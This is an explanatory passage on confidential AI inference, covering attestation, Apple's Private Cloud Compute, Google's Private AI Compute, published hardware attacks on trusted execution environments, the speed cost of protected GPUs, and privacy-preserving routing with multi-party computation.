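Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, notes that the encryption used on disks and networks stops protecting a request once a model starts processing it. An administrator with enough access can then copy the plain text from the server's memory. Google's on-device AI seal relies on a phone's hypervisor to guard private data, but a server's hypervisor belongs to the operator, so here the processor has to keep the hypervisor out too:

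1. The processor sets up a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes AMD's version, SEV-SNP, in which neither the hypervisor nor the server's operating system can decrypt that memory. Intel's version is TDX.
2. The hardware computes a digest of the software that the protected machine loads. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
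3. The protected machine creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a report containing the digest and the public key, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's maker.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the digest with the ones it accepts. This check is called remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request so that only the protected machine can decrypt it.

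A large model also needs GPUs, which have a protected mode and signed evidence of their own.

When a user's computer is too old to run its small model, the journal app solstone checks a server before sending it data. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app checks AMD's signature, a fresh statement of what the server booted, and the GPU's evidence, and refuses processors whose firmware is too old. The accepted values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

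Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. A program that saved every request to a file would pass if the list on the user's device included its digest. Someone therefore has to read the source code, confirm that it produces the published digest, and check that the server ran that version on the day in question. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how auditors can do this with public logs of past attestations.

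Miller also describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. The gateway OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only protected servers. A secret can leak before a request reaches the protected hardware or through badly written software inside it, so this doesn't prove that the hardware failed. But a customer who saw only the label "confidential" could not have told these cases apart.

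### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It ran only on servers with Apple's own chips until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google's data centres. There it uses Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Titan, a Google security chip.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company used the technologies behind Google's Gemini to build its new generation of models. NVIDIA describes them as custom-built by Apple and Google, so they are not the ordinary Gemini service. Google's data centres handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using tools, while Apple's servers continue to run other features.

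These requests can be very personal. The new Siri in iOS 27 can draw on a user's messages and emails, according to *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026). In July, Apple added a notice for features that send data to Google's servers (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud*).

PCC servers are supposed to keep nothing from a request after answering it. Apple also says its staff have no special access to a running server, and that an attacker cannot direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. To make such targeting harder, requests pass through relays run by other companies, and the device proves it is authorized without identifying its owner, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026).

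Outside researchers can inspect the software. Apple publishes the programs that PCC servers run and lists them in a public log, and its devices check each server's attestation against that log. Apple promised researchers the same access to the Google-hosted version, including live servers in a research mode. In a more conventional audit, Ernst & Young examined the controls over how Apple sets up PCC servers. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the year to April 2026.

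The user still has to trust Apple, because its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. If Apple approved a version that copied requests, the public log should contain evidence of it, but someone would have to find the copying code. The user also has to trust the chipmakers. In Google's data centres, Apple reduces how much trust they need by keeping a permanent record of every machine in the fleet. For parts that could leak data if compromised, it also bases attestation on at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor should not be enough to fake a server.

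In June, Apple said the Google-hosted version would move gradually towards the complete set of these protections over the summer preview, so people who tried the new features early may have had less protection than the design describes.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute* names two early uses on Pixel phones: suggestions from the Magic Cue assistant and summaries of transcripts in the Recorder app.

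Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the route a request takes. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and an anonymous token shows that the phone may use the service. A protected machine on an AMD processor then receives the request and passes it through other protected machines to the TPUs. Another protected machine checks the answer against Google's policies before it returns, so Google can filter answers without its staff reading them. This is simpler than spotting an attack spread over many sessions. The system discards the data when the session ends, and Google receives only anonymous statistics.

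The original version required more trust in Google than the five steps above suggest. The phone relied on a public key built into its software instead of checking the processor's report itself. An internal Google system allowed the matching private key to be used only after another had checked the report.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could decide to expose their data, for instance by making its internal checker approve altered software. The reviewers consider some such power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the readable text.

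The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD protection that the first servers depend on. It found a timing weakness in the relay that might let an attacker identify a user under particular conditions. NCC Group rated the weakness hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from its many users makes the timing too noisy to match requests to people.

By September 2026, Google had published a new technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software, and the results of another audit. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that devices will be able to verify that the software is genuine before sending personal data. That would address much of the weakness in the original design, provided outsiders also examine the recorded software.

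Google also plans to end the rule that the system keeps no user data between requests. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a store of encrypted personal context that assistants could use across devices. Only the user's devices would hold the keys. For each request, a device would connect to a protected machine, which would decrypt the data, use it, save anything new and encrypt it again. A thief who copied the store, or a court that ordered Google to hand over its copy, would get only ciphertext. But the store would last for years, so someone who gained control of the user's phone could reach far more than one conversation.

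In November, Google paired a new TPU with AMD processors instead of its own Axion processors for confidential AI work. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google chose AMD because its audited protection software doesn't yet run on Axion.

Businesses can also get confidential computing from Cohere through Model Vault, a service that gives each customer separate servers. Cohere plans to publish all the software that runs the models so that auditors can check it for logging. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to Miller, so users cannot yet count on getting its strongest model with this protection.

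### What protection costs in speed

Protected GPUs lose time mainly when data moves between the processor and the GPU, because each transfer needs encryption. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost normal speed. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical requests. It was close to zero for the largest model and for long texts, because the GPU then spends more time calculating for each byte it receives.

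The team worked with Phala, which sells this kind of service. The test ran models on a single GPU, from an older generation of Nvidia chips than the one in PCC. Models spread over many GPUs, as the largest are, have more transfers to protect, so the 7% may not apply to them. For the blood test, a 7% slowdown would lengthen a six-second response to 6.4 seconds.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on keeping the chips' signing keys secret. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix obtained such keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a probe between a server's processor and its memory. The Intel and AMD processors they tested produce the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same memory address, so an observer can tell when data repeats. From these patterns, they worked out secret keys,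 including keys Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

*Battering RAM* (2025), led by researchers at KU Leuven, used about $50 of parts to break the protections on servers with an older type of memory. The attack requires opening the server and controlling its operating system, which a data centre employee or a small provider that owns its machines might be able to do. Intel and AMD answered that their protections are not designed to stop physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a guarded data centre, but a user who wants protection from the operator still relies on the operator's physical security.

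Some attacks need no physical access. *RMPocalypse* (2025), from ETH Zurich, showed that a malicious hypervisor could tamper with the table AMD processors use to keep it out of protected memory. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, also let a malicious operator interfere with protected machines on AMD processors. AMD issued fixes for both, but they protect only the servers that install them, so solstone's check for old firmware matters.

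Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to protect against people with privileged access. Its record of machines should help against a stolen attestation key, because a key taken from a server bought elsewhere would not belong to a machine in the record. The record would help less if the attacker tampered with a machine that is in it.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

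A server that never held the readable text would not need protected memory. Fully homomorphic encryption, for example, lets the server calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) instead splits the data among several parties so that none of them can read it alone.

To split the number 58 into two shares, a device can pick a random number below 100, say 91, keep it and send the other party 67. The shares add up to 158, and the last two digits are the secret. The other party learns nothing from 67 alone, because every possible secret was equally likely to produce it. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers.

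Each party can add its own shares of two secrets without contacting the other, but to multiply the secrets, the parties have to exchange messages. A language model multiplies constantly, and some of its steps, such as the exponentials that determine how much attention each word gets, turn into long chains of multiplications.

*Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PPRoute, a system that uses multi-party computation (MPC) only to choose which model should answer. PPRoute works with routers that convert a request into a list of numbers and look for the model whose list matches best, taking price into account. The user's device and the routing company do this together on split data. The company doesn't see the request or its list of numbers, and the user doesn't see the company's trained router.

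PPRoute replaces the exponentials with a much simpler function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. This makes the router worse, so the researchers retrain it to imitate the original. PPRoute also compares all the candidate models at once instead of sorting them step by step, which reduces the number of messages. The table gives the time for one routing choice on three sets of test questions.

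| Router | Plain MPC | PPRoute | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSCR | 183–199 s | 9.1–9.4 s | 20–21 times |
| UniRoute | 186–190 s | 8.1–9.9 s | 19–23 times |

The routers chose almost as well as before. The best accuracy each one reached fell by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The speed-up is relative to a slower form of MPC. PPRoute is still many times slower than an ordinary router of this size, which needs well under a second. It would add about nine seconds before the cloud model started on the blood test, while the laptop in the earlier example could finish its whole answer in 5.4 seconds.

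A home connection could lengthen the delay. In a separate test over a 20-gigabyte-per-second link, the final comparison of models took a quarter of a second but exchanged about 10 megabytes. At 20 megabits per second, that exchange alone could take four seconds.

PPRoute also protects the request only while choosing a model. The chosen model is an ordinary one, so its provider still receives the request as readable text, as does any gateway that relays it. The guarantee assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and someone with a log of the chosen models could still get hints about the user's topics, as in Chen's tests. A router this small could run on the laptop instead. That would hide the request from the routing company with almost no delay, but the company would have to give users its trained router.

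### Why not run the whole model this way?

The router's text-reading part has about 22 million parameters and runs once per request, while a chatbot has billions of parameters and runs once for every token it writes, exchanging new rounds of messages each time. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which BERT-base, a language model older and much smaller than a chatbot's, ran more than 60 times slower under MPC.

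The delay is far worse for a chatbot. *PUMA* (2023), by Dong, Lu and colleagues, reports taking about five minutes to produce a single token with a 7-billion-parameter model split among three parties. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. Even a system ten times as fast would take two and a half hours, and the model is smaller than one the laptop could run by itself.

Anderson and colleagues judge that fully homomorphic encryption is also many orders of magnitude too slow for this work. They expect practical AI systems to process readable data for the foreseeable future, so protected hardware is the usable option for large models.

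### Protected servers and the laptop compared

With a local model, the person with the blood test has to trust the laptop, its operating system and the app. With a protected server, they must also trust the chipmakers, the developers of the server software, the company that approves that software and anyone who can physically reach the machine. The server also gathers many people's requests in one place. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* acknowledges that data stored only on devices has no such central point of attack. But a large company probably updates its servers more reliably than most people update their laptops, and malware on the laptop can read a request wherever the model runs.

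Using a protected server leaves more metadata than running a model locally. Relays and anonymous tokens can separate a request from a person's account and address, but a smaller paid service may have neither. Protected memory does not protect network traffic, so a café's Wi-Fi network can still record packet sizes and timing.

Answer quality depends on the model the server runs, not on how the server is protected. Someone who uses solstone's service gets the same small model that a newer computer could run. PCC and Private AI Compute offer much larger models, which can work on the original text, including the details that rewriting would remove. Their explanation of the HbA1c figure would probably be better than the laptop model's, and the letter would need no placeholders.

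The delay should be close to that of an ordinary cloud service, because attestation happens before the text is sent and the measured GPU slowdown is small. The laptop could answer a short request just as quickly. For a long file, or a model that reasons for thousands of tokens, the server would usually be much faster, if there is an internet connection and the server passes attestation.
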